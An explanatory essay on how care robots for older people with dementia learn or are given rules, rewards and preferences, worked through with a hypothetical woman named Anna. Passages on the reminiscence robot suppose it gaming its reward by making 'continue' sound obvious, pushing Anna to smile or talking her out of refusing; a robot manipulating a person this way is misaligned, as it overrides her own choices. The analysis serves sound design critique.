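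This result is weaker than it looks. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers (85%), and the one who agreed least did so on 75%. About 60% of the questions were also cases the program had learned from. The Andersons expect to improve the result by rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly, but that could raise the score without making the rule better.

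The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment or accept the decision. The Andersons think machines are less likely to work in such a sensitive area, but Anna's robot faces a milder form of this question whenever she turns down her balance exercises. The test also measures only whether ethicists approve of the robot's choices. Residents didn't judge those choices, and nobody checked whether residents were better off.

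### What would have to change for Anna

Imagine that Anna and her neighbour both take a diuretic, a drug that makes them need the toilet often. Their doctor enters "some harm" for a missed dose. The neighbour worries about her heart and would want the doctor to know if she missed one. Anna skips the tablet on fine mornings because she can't garden if she has to keep going indoors, and she has thought about the risk and accepts it. The robot reports both women, because notifying is two degrees better on harm and so meets the harm clause.

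The doctor would be wrong to enter "none" for Anna, because the missed dose is as bad for her heart as for her neighbour's. Anna differs from her neighbour in how much harm she will accept for the sake of her freedom, and the minimums in the rule are the place to reflect that. Suppose the scale for harm ran from −2 to 2, with 1 for some harm and 2 for considerable harm. For Anna, the harm clause could require a difference of 3 instead of 1, and the autonomy clause could allow a difference of −3 on harm instead of −1. The robot would then accept her refusal when some harm was at stake and still report it when the harm was considerable. Her neighbour could keep the original numbers.

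Some of the degrees may not suit Anna either. In Anderson and colleagues' example for the later robot, notifying scores −2 on autonomy, warning −1 and reminding 0, so a reminder counts as no intrusion for anyone. The man in New Hampshire who resented his daily reminder about shoes would presumably disagree. None of the robot's ten perceptions concerns what the person cares about or why they refused.

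The medication rule also fails on the choice that matters most to Anna. On an icy morning the robot could phone her daughter, who would talk her out of gardening, or it could leave her alone. Suppose phoning scores 1 on harm, −2 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, and leaving her alone scores the opposite on each. Phoning is then two degrees better on harm, which meets the harm clause, but leaving her alone is four degrees better on benefit, which meets the benefit clause. By the rule, each action is preferable to the other. The ethicist's cases didn't reveal this problem because harm and benefit were both reasons to take the medicine, whereas here they conflict. A weighted sum like the SEIQoL-DW index would produce an answer, but Anderson and Anderson rejected fixed weights after proving they could not capture how the duties interact.

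GenEth could learn to handle the icy morning if someone, such as Anna, gave it a verdict on a similar case. The method doesn't require verdicts to come from ethicists. The Andersons distrust people's own intuitions because self-interest distorts them, but that objection is weak when the decision is mainly about Anna's own life. It would be more serious if she didn't understand the risk. The medication rule assumes a competent adult, but Anna may one day refuse a tablet because she believes she has already taken it.

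### Acting only where ethicists agree

The Andersons answer the complaint that ethicists are deciding for everyone by arguing that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. They also think agreement is likely in the areas where robots will work. They hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Disagreement can still be useful, because GenEth shows whether the ethicists differ over which features matter, how strongly each is present or how much weight it deserves.

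The agreement the Andersons need is also fairly modest, because ethicists have to agree only about particular cases, not about moral theory. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, for instance, defends a machine with a single duty, to "satisfice expected welfare", which means aiming for enough welfare but not necessarily the most. Someone who holds that view could still agree with the Andersons that the robot should notify the doctor when a patient will come to harm.

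But the restriction is hard to apply to the medication robot. If ethicists disagree about whether to report Anna's missed tablet, the robot should presumably leave the decision to a human. To do that, it would have to tell the doctor, which Anna objects to. If it stays silent, it has sided with Anna. Handing over the decision is neutral only when the person does not mind the handover, and someone who values her privacy would mind it a lot.

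It is also unclear how much agreement is enough. At least one ethicist disagreed with the program on 11 of the 28 test questions, and the Andersons counted a majority as a consensus. Even a unanimous panel could be wrong about Anna, because its members judge a patient who simply "doesn't want to take it" and don't know about Anna's garden or her reasons. Other researchers have instead interviewed care-home residents and staff about their values.

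### Rules with exceptions

A group at the University of York and its partners write rules for robots directly, with help from lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users. The group calls these SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. If the user is highly distressed, it opens them anyway. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that such rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions and do not set its overall objectives. A robot could therefore follow every rule and still need some other account of what makes Anna's life better.

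In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a home robot for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. At mealtimes, the robot tells the person within 10 minutes, or reminds them later if they are busy. If the smoke alarm goes off, it calls for help within 2 minutes. If the person is on the floor, it calls for help within 4 minutes, but if they do not assent, it must not call during that time.

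Software can check such rules for faults before anyone builds the robot, and it found two here. If the person fell and refused help, and the smoke alarm went off a minute later, the robot would be both required to call for help and forbidden to. Calinescu and colleagues removed this conflict by shortening the ban on calling from 4 minutes to 1. The robot would also leave an unconscious person on the floor, because they could not assent. The researchers therefore made the ban apply only if the person is responsive, which the robot must be able to check.

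Under the shorter ban, if Anna slips in the kitchen, is unhurt and tells the robot not to call anyone, it has to respect her refusal for only one minute, even when nothing is burning. An exception for smoke alone would have removed the conflict and still given her the full four minutes. The software can find a contradiction between two rules, but people still have to decide whose interests take priority when they fix it.

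Exceptions are easier to fit to one person than numerical minimums are. Anna's nurse could add "unless Anna is about to garden, then remind her at noon" to a rule about the diuretic, and Anna could read it and object. But Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that a user's preferences may be unknown until the robot is in use, and that researchers do not yet know how it could adapt to them without losing the guarantees that the checks provide. Each new exception for Anna could conflict with an existing rule, so the software would have to recheck the whole set.

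## Robots rewarded for a good mood in dementia care

Unlike the Andersons' robot, a robot with a reward function adds up points over a whole session. Fengpei Yuan, a roboticist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, has worked with colleagues on two care robots with hand-written reward functions. One helps with daily tasks and the other talks about old photographs. Both lose points when the person is angry, unhappy or confused, and the photograph robot also gains points when the person is cheerful. The researchers trained and tested both robots only on simulated patients, so the scores measure how well each robot handles the researchers' own model of dementia.

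### Helping with the shopping

Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*, simulate a person with mild or moderate dementia who has a task to finish, such as finding three items on a shopping list. The person may be forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged, in any combination, which gives 2⁴ = 16 states. At each step the robot can offer no help, encourage the person ("Keep at it"), hint with a question ("Is there anything missing?") or give an instruction ("Check the recipe again"). After five failed attempts, the robot moves on to the next part of the task.

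| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The person is angry | −5 |
| The person is forgetful, confused or disengaged | −1 for each |
| Another attempt, another time step | −1 for each |
| The person completes part of the task | +50 |
| The robot's last help was encouragement, a question or an instruction | −1, −3 or −5 |
| The robot skips part of the task | −10 |
| The person completes the whole task | +20 |

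The deductions for helping apply when the person completes a part. Yuan and colleagues included them so the robot would give the least help that works and leave the person as independent as possible.

A table of probabilities determines how the simulated patient changes from one step to the next. A patient who is doing well and gets no help has a 30% chance of becoming forgetful, 30% of becoming confused, 20% of losing interest and 5% of getting angry, and almost never recovers from any of these without help. The language model GPT-4o turns the patient's state into a description of speech and gestures, and a second copy of GPT-4o infers the state from that description for the robot. The second copy makes mistakes, such as interpreting the patient's question about what to do next as forgetfulness. Yuan and colleagues based the probabilities on assumptions and on qualitative observations from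 earlier studies, and they acknowledge that their patient model covers general situations and not the variety among people with dementia.

The trained robot scored about 140 points per run, compared with about 70 for one that chose its actions at random. It learned to encourage the person whenever they were angry, and to give instructions when they were both forgetful and confused. Every simulated patient follows the same probabilities, although the paper calls the robot's behaviour personalised. The robot was also almost certain to learn to encourage angry people, because in the model they stay angry unless it does, and encouragement works 95% of the time. In one simulated exchange, the patient complains that the task is "just annoying" and the robot replies, "You're doing great," which would annoy some real people even more.

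Oddly, the best policy asks a hinting question even when the person is doing well, and none of the policies at the end of training left such a person alone. Asking raises the chance of completing a part of the task, which requires that the person has started it and is in none of the four bad conditions. Without help, the chance of avoiding all four at the next step is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 37%. A question rules out new forgetfulness and confusion, which raises the chance to 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%. The robot loses 3 points for asking and earns 50 for a completed part. Unneeded help never irritates the simulated patient, so only the 3-point penalty discourages it. Yuan and colleagues caution that a higher score does not necessarily mean better care.

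### Talking about old photographs

In reminiscence therapy, a therapist or carer uses photographs, music or other reminders to help people with dementia talk about their past. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to lead such conversations. The robot distinguishes 18 states of the person, based on their last answer (relevant, irrelevant or none), their emotion (positive, neutral or negative) and whether they are confused. It chooses among six actions: asking an easy, moderate or hard question, repeating, explaining and comforting.

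The simulated patient comes from an earlier paper, *Learning-Based Strategy Design for Robot-Assisted Reminiscence Therapy*, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who used qualitative studies to set the probability of each change in the patient's state. Harder questions make a relevant answer and a good mood less likely, and confusion more likely. Most of the reward numbers also come from that paper.

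| What happens | Points |
|---|---|
| No answer | −2 |
| Irrelevant answer to a hard question, a moderate one, or any other action | 1.75, 0.75 or 0.3 |
| Relevant answer to a hard question, a moderate one, or any other action | 3, 2 or 0.75 |
| Negative, neutral or positive emotion | −3, +1 or +2 |
| Confused, or not confused | −2.5 or +2 |
| The session ends early | −200 |
| The session lasts 50 rounds or uses all the reminders | +15 |

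The robot earns the most in a round, 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, when the person gives a relevant answer to a hard question and is happy and not confused. It earns −2 − 3 + 2 = −3 when the person is silent and unhappy but not confused.

These weights are the researchers' judgement of how much talking is worth compared with feeling good. In 2021 they also tried a version that gave 10 points instead of 3 for a relevant answer to a hard question, and the robot learned different actions in three of the 18 states. They suggested that the right weights might depend on a person's personality and needs, and planned to adjust them with therapists and people with dementia.

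Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted the robot to learn faster. Training took 45,000 simulated sessions, far more than any patient could complete. The researchers first let the robot act at random and used the data to estimate which actions cause which changes. These estimates then guided its choices during training. For a confused person who had given an irrelevant answer in a neutral mood, for example, they estimated that explaining would earn 4.3 points more than asking an easy question. Two nurse practitioners who specialise in dementia found the causal pattern consistent with their knowledge. The guided robot did better early on, but a robot trained without the estimates eventually reached similar scores, and the guided robot did worse if it kept following the estimates after training.

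The researchers also wrote a fixed policy into the instructions for GPT-5, which then played the robot in a sample conversation. Under this policy, the robot comforts anyone who is unhappy but not confused, and explains or repeats the question to anyone who is confused. Otherwise it asks an easy question, or a moderate one if the person has just answered relevantly in a good mood. It never asks a hard question, even though a good answer to one earns the most points, presumably because the risk of confusing or upsetting the person outweighs the extra point.

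### The price of stopping

Suppose Anna's robot uses this reward, and by round 10 of 50 she is silent and unhappy. Over forty more rounds like that, the robot would lose 120 points, or 105 after the bonus for finishing. It would lose 200 by ending the session now, so it would score higher by continuing. The discount factor used in training, 0.95, widens the gap, because it reduces the total for the forty rounds and the bonus to about −50. If Anna were also confused, the robot would lose 7.5 points per round, but even an endless series of such rounds would add up to −7.5/(1 − 0.95) = −150, so the robot would still score higher by continuing, however miserable she was.

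The example is limited because the robot cannot end a session itself. Zhao and colleagues do not define an early ending, but in the 2021 model a session ends after 50 rounds, after 15 reminders or when the patient chooses to stop, so the penalty for ending early presumably applies to the patient's choice. After two rounds in a row of confusion or negative emotion, the program automatically offers the patient a choice of stopping, continuing or changing the picture. Anna would get a chance to leave long before the fortieth bad round. However, the simulated patient always picks one of the three options, which a woman who has stopped talking might not do.

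Since the robot cannot withhold the offer, it mainly learns from the penalty to avoid two bad rounds in a row. It usually does this by comforting Anna, as the designers intended. But if a later version also chose the wording of the offer, it could avoid losing 200 points by making "continue" sound like the obvious answer.

The offer also comes only after bad rounds, so a simulated patient who is cheerful but has had enough cannot leave, though real people do. In April 2026 the same laboratory reported a trial in which 11 people with dementia talked about their own photographs with a Pepper robot that ran on GPT-4o and had no mood reward. One woman lost interest after three rounds, although software rated her expression as positive in 89% of video frames (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026, *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture …*).

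### Whether a camera can read a mood

In the simulations, the researchers' program defines the patient's emotion, but a robot in Anna's kitchen would have to infer hers, probably from her face, voice and words. In the trial with Pepper, these signals often disagreed. Another woman stayed on topic in 92% of her turns and usually shared something personal, but the software found no positive expression on her face. A robot rewarded for positive facial expressions would count her conversation as a failure and the three-round conversation as a success. The software may have misread her, or she may not smile while she reminisces. Zhao, Lopez and colleagues compared some of the software's labels with human judgements, but they do not present the labels as clinically accurate.

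Software that recognizes facial expressions makes more mistakes with older faces. In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) tested five publicly available models on posed photographs of 171 adults. The models correctly identified between 47% and 78% of expressions on people aged 69 to 80, which was 12 to 15 percentage points below their results for young adults. Human raters also did worse with older faces, but their accuracy fell by only 9 points, from 85% to 76%.

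For a care robot, the type of mistake a model makes matters more than its average accuracy. Two of the models were trained on AffectNet, a large collection of internet photographs. They recognised over 90% of young adults' neutral faces but only about 30% of older people's, and classified 62% of the older neutral faces as sad or angry. The reminiscence robot's reward adds 1 point for a neutral emotion and subtracts 3 for a negative one, so each of these mistakes would lower it by 4 points. If Anna were looking quietly at a photograph, the robot would probably try to comfort her, and after two such mistakes in a row it would ask whether she wanted to stop. The other three models, trained on a different collection, did better on neutral faces but often missed fear, disgust and anger in older people. All five recognised happiness almost perfectly at every age, so with any of them, the surest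 way for a robot to get a good mood reading would be to make Anna smile.

Retraining can fix some of this. When Wang retrained only the last layer of each model on photographs of 36 older people, the gap between young and old shrank to about 4 points or less. But Wang used posed studio photographs, and spontaneous expressions may be harder to read. *Remembering past emotions* (2025) also mentions glasses, which can hide the area around the eyes.

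Evidence on people with dementia is scarcer, and little of it shows how often software gets one person's mood right. For *The Effectiveness of Facial Expression Recognition in Detecting Emotional Responses*, Liu, Wang and Yu (2021) played music, birdsong and the sound of a stream to people with dementia in a care facility. The program FaceReader rated their expressions as more positive with each sound than without. This suggests FaceReader can detect an average change across a group, but a reward function needs a correct reading of one person at one moment.

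The most encouraging figures are for detecting pain. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* (2021) describes a system that monitored older people during potentially painful physiotherapy. Its area under the curve was 0.86 for people with dementia and 0.85 for people without. This is the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen painful moment above a randomly chosen painless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers identified painful moments from facial movements, not patients' reports, so the system can recognise a grimace about equally well in both groups. That would be useful for someone who can no longer describe her pain, but contentment and grief have no such clear expression.

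### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

Since 2 February 2025 (Lumenova AI, 2026), the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban does not stop a robot from reading Anna's face in her own kitchen, but a care home is a workplace, so a robot there could break the law if it also read the nurses' faces.

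Outside those settings, the Act permits emotion recognition from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, but classes it as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems will have to assess and manage the risks, among other duties. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July, partly because the technical standards were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists biometrics, which include emotion recognition, under the earlier date.

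As of late 2026, the Act's main specific requirement for a robot that reads Anna's mood is therefore disclosure. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) confirms that the Act's transparency obligations, which cover emotion recognition, began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU rules seek to expose AI interactions from August 2026* explains that organisations using such a system must tell the people exposed to it. A home-care service would have to inform Anna, but her daughter probably would not have to if she had bought the robot privately. Even if Anna were told, she might forget within a week while the robot continued to read her face.

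### Grief, effort and refusal

Even if the robot's readings were accurate, its designers would still have to decide what to reward. Suppose the robot shows Anna a photograph of her late husband planting the roses and asks a moderately hard question about him. She answers clearly but sadly, so the robot gets 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 point for the round. If it asks an easy question about a film comedy and she answers with a laugh, it gets 0.75 + 2 + 2 = 4.75 points. A robot that learned from this difference would leave her husband out of the conversation. The simulation could not show this effect because the simulated patient reacts to every picture with the same probabilities.

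In the trial with Pepper by Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o could label what people said as "positive", "distress" or "bittersweet", the last being for this kind of harmless sadness mixed with appreciation. The researchers used the label to describe conversations, but a designer could reward a bittersweet round as highly as a cheerful one. The robot would still have to distinguish sadness that Anna wants to stay with from sadness that she wants to escape, and she may use the same words for both. She could settle this by telling the robot in advance that she likes to talk about her husband even when it makes her cry.

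The robot that helps with tasks has a similar problem with effort. Suppose Anna is pruning and cannot remember which bushes she has done. The robot loses 3 points for every extra step while she is forgetful, one each for the forgetfulness, the attempt and the time. If she also gets angry, it loses 8. It loses only 2 points more for telling her which bush comes next than for giving her a hint, and in the model telling her ends the forgetfulness 95% of the time instead of 60%. So the trained robot gives instructions to someone who is forgetful but otherwise fine. Anna may prefer to work it out herself, even if it takes all afternoon and makes her cross. A larger deduction for instructions would suit her, but not a neighbour who just wants to get the job done. Some researchers avoid choosing such weights by letting the robot learn them from each person's reactions.

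Neither model has a state for a person who chooses to stop or not take part. If Anna puts down her secateurs because she has done enough for the day, the first robot can only classify her as disengaged and try to motivate her. If she doesn't feel like talking about a photograph, the second robot loses 2 points for her silence. A designer could add refusal as a separate event and score it at zero, but the robot would still gain by talking her out of refusing when it expected the session to score above zero, and by getting her to refuse early when it expected a score below zero. A fixed rule that ends the activity when she says no would protect her better, as long as the robot could not influence whether she says it. The designer could also leave the sessions she ends out of the training data, but then the robot would never learn which of its habits make her want to stop.

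## A robot that learns favourite activities from ratings and behaviour

A robot can also start with no information about what a particular person enjoys and learn by trying different activities. Researchers at the Carlos III University of Madrid (UC3M) built Mini, a furry tabletop robot with a touch screen, to entertain older people and lead memory and attention exercises. In *Personalizing Activity Selection in Assistive Social Robots*, Maroto-Gómez, Malfaz and colleagues (2024) programmed Mini to learn which photos, videos and music each user likes. It can learn from explicit feedback, which people give on purpose, and from implicit feedback, which it infers from what they do.

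### One number for each activity

The learning method is called a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines pays best. Unlike the reminiscence robot with its 18 states, a bandit does not distinguish between situations, so Anna rested and Anna tired are the same to it. Mini keeps one value, Q, for each activity, from 0 (she dislikes it) to 5 (she loves it). Every Q starts at 5, so that the robot has a reason to try everything. After each activity it receives a reward r between 0 and 5 and updates the value:

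Q ← Q + 0.5(r − Q)

This moves Q halfway towards the latest reward. If Anna's garden photos have a Q of 5 and she rates them 1 on a bad afternoon, Q falls to 3. If she rates them 5 the next day, it rises to 4. The latest reward makes up half of the value and the one before it a quarter. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues wanted the robot to keep adapting because tastes change, and they chose a learning rate of 0.5 after simulating four rates. The drawback is that a single bad afternoon can change the value a lot.

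Half the time, the user picks the next activity from a menu. Otherwise, Mini picks one at random, favouring activities with a high Q and those it has seldom played. It uses the Boltzmann distribution, which in its usual form makes the chance of each activity proportional to e^(Q/T). The temperature, T, is 5, so an activity the user loves is only e^(5/5), or about 2.7, times as likely to come up as one she can't stand.

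### Ratings, behaviour or both

The explicit reward is the rating from 0 to 5 that the user taps on the screen after an activity. The implicit reward comes from three facts about what happened:

r = 2 × chosen + 2 × finished + 1 × typical length

Each term is 1 if true and 0 if not. "Chosen" means the user picked the activity, and "typical length" means the time spent on it was within one standard deviation of the average for all users. The researchers gave choosing and finishing twice the weight because they considered them more relevant and reliable. In a combined version, Mini asks for a rating after about half the activities and averages it with the implicit reward. When it doesn't ask, it uses the implicit reward alone.

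The researchers tested the three versions on 24 university students aged 20 to 30, eight for each version. The students first rated 15 activities in an online survey. The researchers included two of these, photos of sad moments and recordings of noise, because they expected people to dislike them. Each student then used the robot for at least five 20-minute sessions over four weeks, and most did more. At the end, the researchers compared the robot's values with the survey ratings.

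| | Explicit | Implicit | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.355 | 1.662 | 0.772 |
| Rank correlation | 0.567 | 0.178 | 0.811 |
| Activities per person | 88.5 | 104 | 143 |

The error is the root mean square of the differences between the robot's values and the survey ratings. The rank correlation measures how well the robot ranked the activities, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. For implicit feedback, the correlation was not statistically significant.

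A robot that assumed the average survey rating, about 3.2, for every activity and every student would have had an error of about 1.4. Explicit feedback did hardly better, although it put the activities roughly in order, and implicit feedback did worse.

Surprisingly, the combined version beat the explicit one, even though the survey asked for the same kind of rating that the explicit version collects. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of feedback complement each other. But the students in the combined group did many more activities, which gave the robot more to learn from. It played noise to each of them about eight times, compared with three in the explicit group and four in the implicit group. This gap could be due to chance, since each group had eight people and the researchers found no significant difference in how often the groups did each activity.

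Some of the published values also don't fit the stated learning rate of 0.5. Two students in the explicit group heard noise only once, and its value fell from 5 to 4.6. At the stated rate, one whole-number rating can only produce a multiple of 0.5, but at a rate of 0.1, a rating of 1 would produce 4.6. If the robot at least sometimes learned more slowly than the paper describes, the extra practice in the combined group would have mattered more.

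The survey is a weak standard because it recorded what the students thought they liked before they had used the robot. If a student discovered in the second week that she enjoyed cooking videos, a robot that learned this would have a larger error than one that didn't.

### An activity that Anna sits through

Suppose Mini learns from Anna's behaviour alone. She never stops anything, because she thinks it would be rude or doesn't know how.

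| What happens | Chosen | Finished | Typical length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She picks an old comedy and watches it to the end | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Mini suggests a quiz, which she dislikes but sits through | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mini suggests songs from her youth, which she loves | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| She picks garden photos, but her daughter rings and she breaks off early | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The quiz's value starts at 5, falls to 4, 3.5 and 3.25, and settles at 3 however often she endures it. The songs' value follows the same path. Nothing that Mini suggests can earn more than 3, so the robot cannot tell that she enjoys the songs and dislikes the quiz unless she later picks the songs herself, which she won't do if she has forgotten they are on the menu. At a temperature of 5, a favourite with a value of 5 would come up only about one and a half times as often as the quiz.

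Asking Anna for ratings helps only partly. In the combined version, if she gives the quiz a 0 every time Mini asks, the reward is 1.5 when Mini asks and 3 when it doesn't. The quiz then averages 2.25, near the middle of the scale, even though she rejected it every time she was asked. In the explicit version, its score would fall towards 0.

In the experiment, four of the eight students in the implicit group had given noise a 1 in the survey, but Mini's final value for it was above 4 for each of them. This was partly because noise started at 5 and Mini played it only twice to each student. Mini doesn't record how uncertain each value is, so it can't distinguish an activity it has never tried from a firm favourite.

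The formula would also get other things about Anna wrong. If she lingers over garden photos much longer than other people do, she loses the point for typical length. If a carer picks something for her on the touch screen, Mini records the choice as hers.

### Older people and the stop button

Giving an activity two points when the user finishes it makes sense only if people stop activities they dislike. To stop Mini, the user touches its shoulder and then confirms on the screen. Mahmoudi Asl, Toribio-Guzmán and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the User Experience and Usability of the MINI Robot*, watched ten people aged 65 and over try this, five with mild dementia and five with mild cognitive impairment. Eight of them needed an instructor's help to pause an activity the first time, including all five with dementia. On the second attempt, half still needed help with how to do it. A robot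 that counted every completed activity as a success would be learning partly from people who could not stop the activity without help.

Some participants also had trouble giving ratings. Three of the ten needed help answering the first time Mini asked "Did you like the task?", one needed help the second time, and six the third. Some had trouble with the touch screen, for example because they tapped it with their fingernails, and others did not know what to say. Participants still gave Mini an average usability score of 68.3 out of 100, just above the 68 that counts as good.

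Mahmoudi Asl and colleagues tested whether people could use Mini, not whether it learned what they liked. MENIR's *The project* describes tests that had begun in day centres and pilots planned for nursing homes and private homes. The MENIR project, which aimed to make Mini sturdy enough to manufacture, ended in September 2025, according to UC3M's *MENIR*. No test of the learning method with older people seems to have been published. In *A Robot Companion with Adaptive Object Preferences and Emotional Responses Enhances Naturalness*, Maroto-Gómez, Álvarez-Arias and colleagues (2025) instead gave Mini its own likes and dislikes, so that users look after it as they would a Tamagotchi. Participants found this version more natural but no more likeable.

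### Learning from comparisons

A rating of 3 can mean different things to two people, or to one person on different days. It is often easier to say which of two things one prefers. To learn from such choices, a robot needs a formula for how a person's preferences lead to what they pick. The usual one, which also lies behind the reward models for chatbots, gives the probability that someone picks A over B:

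P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Here R(A) is how much the person values A. If both options are equally good, the person picks each with probability one half. The larger the difference, the more reliably the person picks the better one, but they can always pick the worse one by mistake.

Suppose a robot can remind Anna to drink something either with a soft chime or by rolling up to her and speaking. It starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer the chime or the voice, and that the one she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other 0. If she prefers the chime, she will pick it with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, and if she prefers the voice, she will pick the chime 27% of the time. When she picks the chime, the robot becomes 73% sure that she prefers it. This rises to 88% if she picks it a second time and 95% if she picks it a third.

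These numbers depend on how consistent the robot assumes Anna is. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) includes a rationality parameter, β (beta), which multiplies the values in the exponents. The example above uses a β of 1. If Anna's answers are much less steady and her β is 0.2, the same three choices justify only 65% confidence, and a robot that still assumes 1 will be far too confident. To reach 95%, it would need fifteen more choices for the chime than for the voice. As Anna's memory gets worse, the robot will probably need to ask her more questions while she finds each one harder to answer.

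Most robots have more than two ways of doing something, so researchers usually describe each behaviour by a list of features, such as speed, and assume that R is a weighted sum of them. Because the robot learns the weights, it can learn from one choice about behaviours the person has never seen. A person can also rank several behaviours at once. The model treats the ranking as picking the best, then the best of the rest, and so on.

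The robot still has to decide which behaviours to show the person. It learns most when she ranks options that it can't yet rank from its current estimate of her preferences. As the estimate improves, however, she tends not to like these options much, and she may conclude that the robot isn't learning. If the robot instead shows small variations on its best guess, the options get better but look so similar that she ranks them almost at random.

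*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in an algorithm called CMA-ES-IG. It generates many variations around the current best guess, sorts them into clusters and shows the person the centre of each cluster. The options improve over time but remain easy to tell apart. In simulations with 32 features, the algorithm estimated people's weights better than either approach alone. With only four features, choosing the most informative options was more accurate than CMA-ES-IG.

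The researchers then asked 14 university students aged 19 to 32 to teach two robots by ranking three movements at a time. One robot was an arm that handed over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and the other was Blossom, a small tabletop robot that expressed happiness, sadness or anger through gestures.

| | CMA-ES-IG | Variations on the best guess | Most informative options |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot adapts to me (0–8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
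| Easy to use (0–8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Average rank (0 = worst, 2 = best) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

The students clearly preferred CMA-ES-IG, although it was not significantly easier to use than the method that picks the most informative options. These scores measure how the teaching felt to the students, and the study could not establish which method came closest to a student's true weights, because nobody can observe them. Dennler and colleagues acknowledge that students may not represent the people who would need such robots, and suggest testing the method with people who have limited mobility.

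### Turning complaints into rules

People can also just say what bothers them. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) tried this with ten adults whose arms were partly or completely paralysed and whose average age was 45. The participants watched videos of a wheeled robot fetching things in a kitchen and gave their preferences about its speed, how often it should announce what it was doing and how far away it should stay. Each person tried three methods.

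With a questionnaire, participants picked a level for each setting in seven situations, which took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average. With free comments, they said or typed whatever they liked after each phase of the task, using between 4 and 226 words, which took 6 minutes and 16 seconds. With comparisons, they had 153 pairs to judge, but the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes, when they had finished about 41. At that pace, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

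Comments were much less tiring than comparisons. Their advantage over the questionnaire was smaller. People found commenting less demanding mentally and physically than the questionnaire, although it took two minutes longer. The robot also asked about every pair instead of choosing the most useful ones, which made the comparisons easier to beat. Shankar and colleagues argue that even a well-chosen set of comparisons would be too many for people with severe impairments, but they did not test this.

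A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turns the comments into rules. For each phase of the task, it first sorts what the person said using a framework from occupational therapy, which separates things like muscle weakness from habits and values. It then writes down a default, any exceptions and the reasons for them. In one of the paper's examples, the robot keeps a medium distance by default but a high distance when it approaches the person's side, because a stroke survivor was uncomfortable with it there. Finally, the model converts these statements into a series of yes-or-no questions that the robot can follow. The system does this ten times, and a second language model selects the version with the fewest structural faults.

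Two experts traced all 42 statements into the finished rules and found no mistakes. Three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and in line with what people asked for, and the participants largely agreed that the settings suited them. But the participants never experienced the rules in action, and the researchers did not compare the resulting behaviour with what the other two methods would have produced. The therapists also noticed that the rules don't change over time. A person who gets used to the robot may want fewer announcements, but the system wouldn't reduce them unless she asked.

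Rules can capture some preferences that a weighted sum cannot. Shankar and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but hates a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. If speed and silence each add to the reward, the fast and silent robot always gets the highest reward. A rule can make the robot speak before it moves fast. Anna could also read the rule, as she could the rules that the Andersons' program learned. A carer could check the reason written next to it.

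All ten participants had little or no cognitive impairment, averaging 33.9 out of 35 on the cognitive part of a standard test of independence. Someone with dementia might forget what the robot did before she could comment on it. She might also complain about the robot when she is upset about something else.

### When the robot should ask

Both Mini and these preference learners settle on an estimate and then act as if it were right. A robot that accounts for its uncertainty has a reason to ask before acting. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described this situation as a game in which a person and a robot share one objective, but only the person knows what it is. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers now usually call such games assistance games.

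Suppose Anna has stopped halfway through pruning, and the robot could phone a neighbour who has offered to help. If she would like help, the call is worth 4 to her. If she wants to finish the roses herself, it costs her 6. Leaving her alone is worth 0. The robot thinks there is a 70% chance that she would like help, so phoning without asking is worth

0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1

on average. If it asks first, it phones only when she says yes. A question interrupts her, which costs 0.5, so asking is worth

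0.7 × 4 − 0.5 = 2.3

The robot should therefore ask. If it were 95% sure, phoning at once would be worth 3.5 and asking 3.3, so it would phone without asking. It would do the same at 70% if the penalty for a question were 2 instead of 0.5, perhaps because it had already asked Anna five questions that morning. A robot that learns how much Anna hates being asked will guess more often and will sometimes guess wrong.

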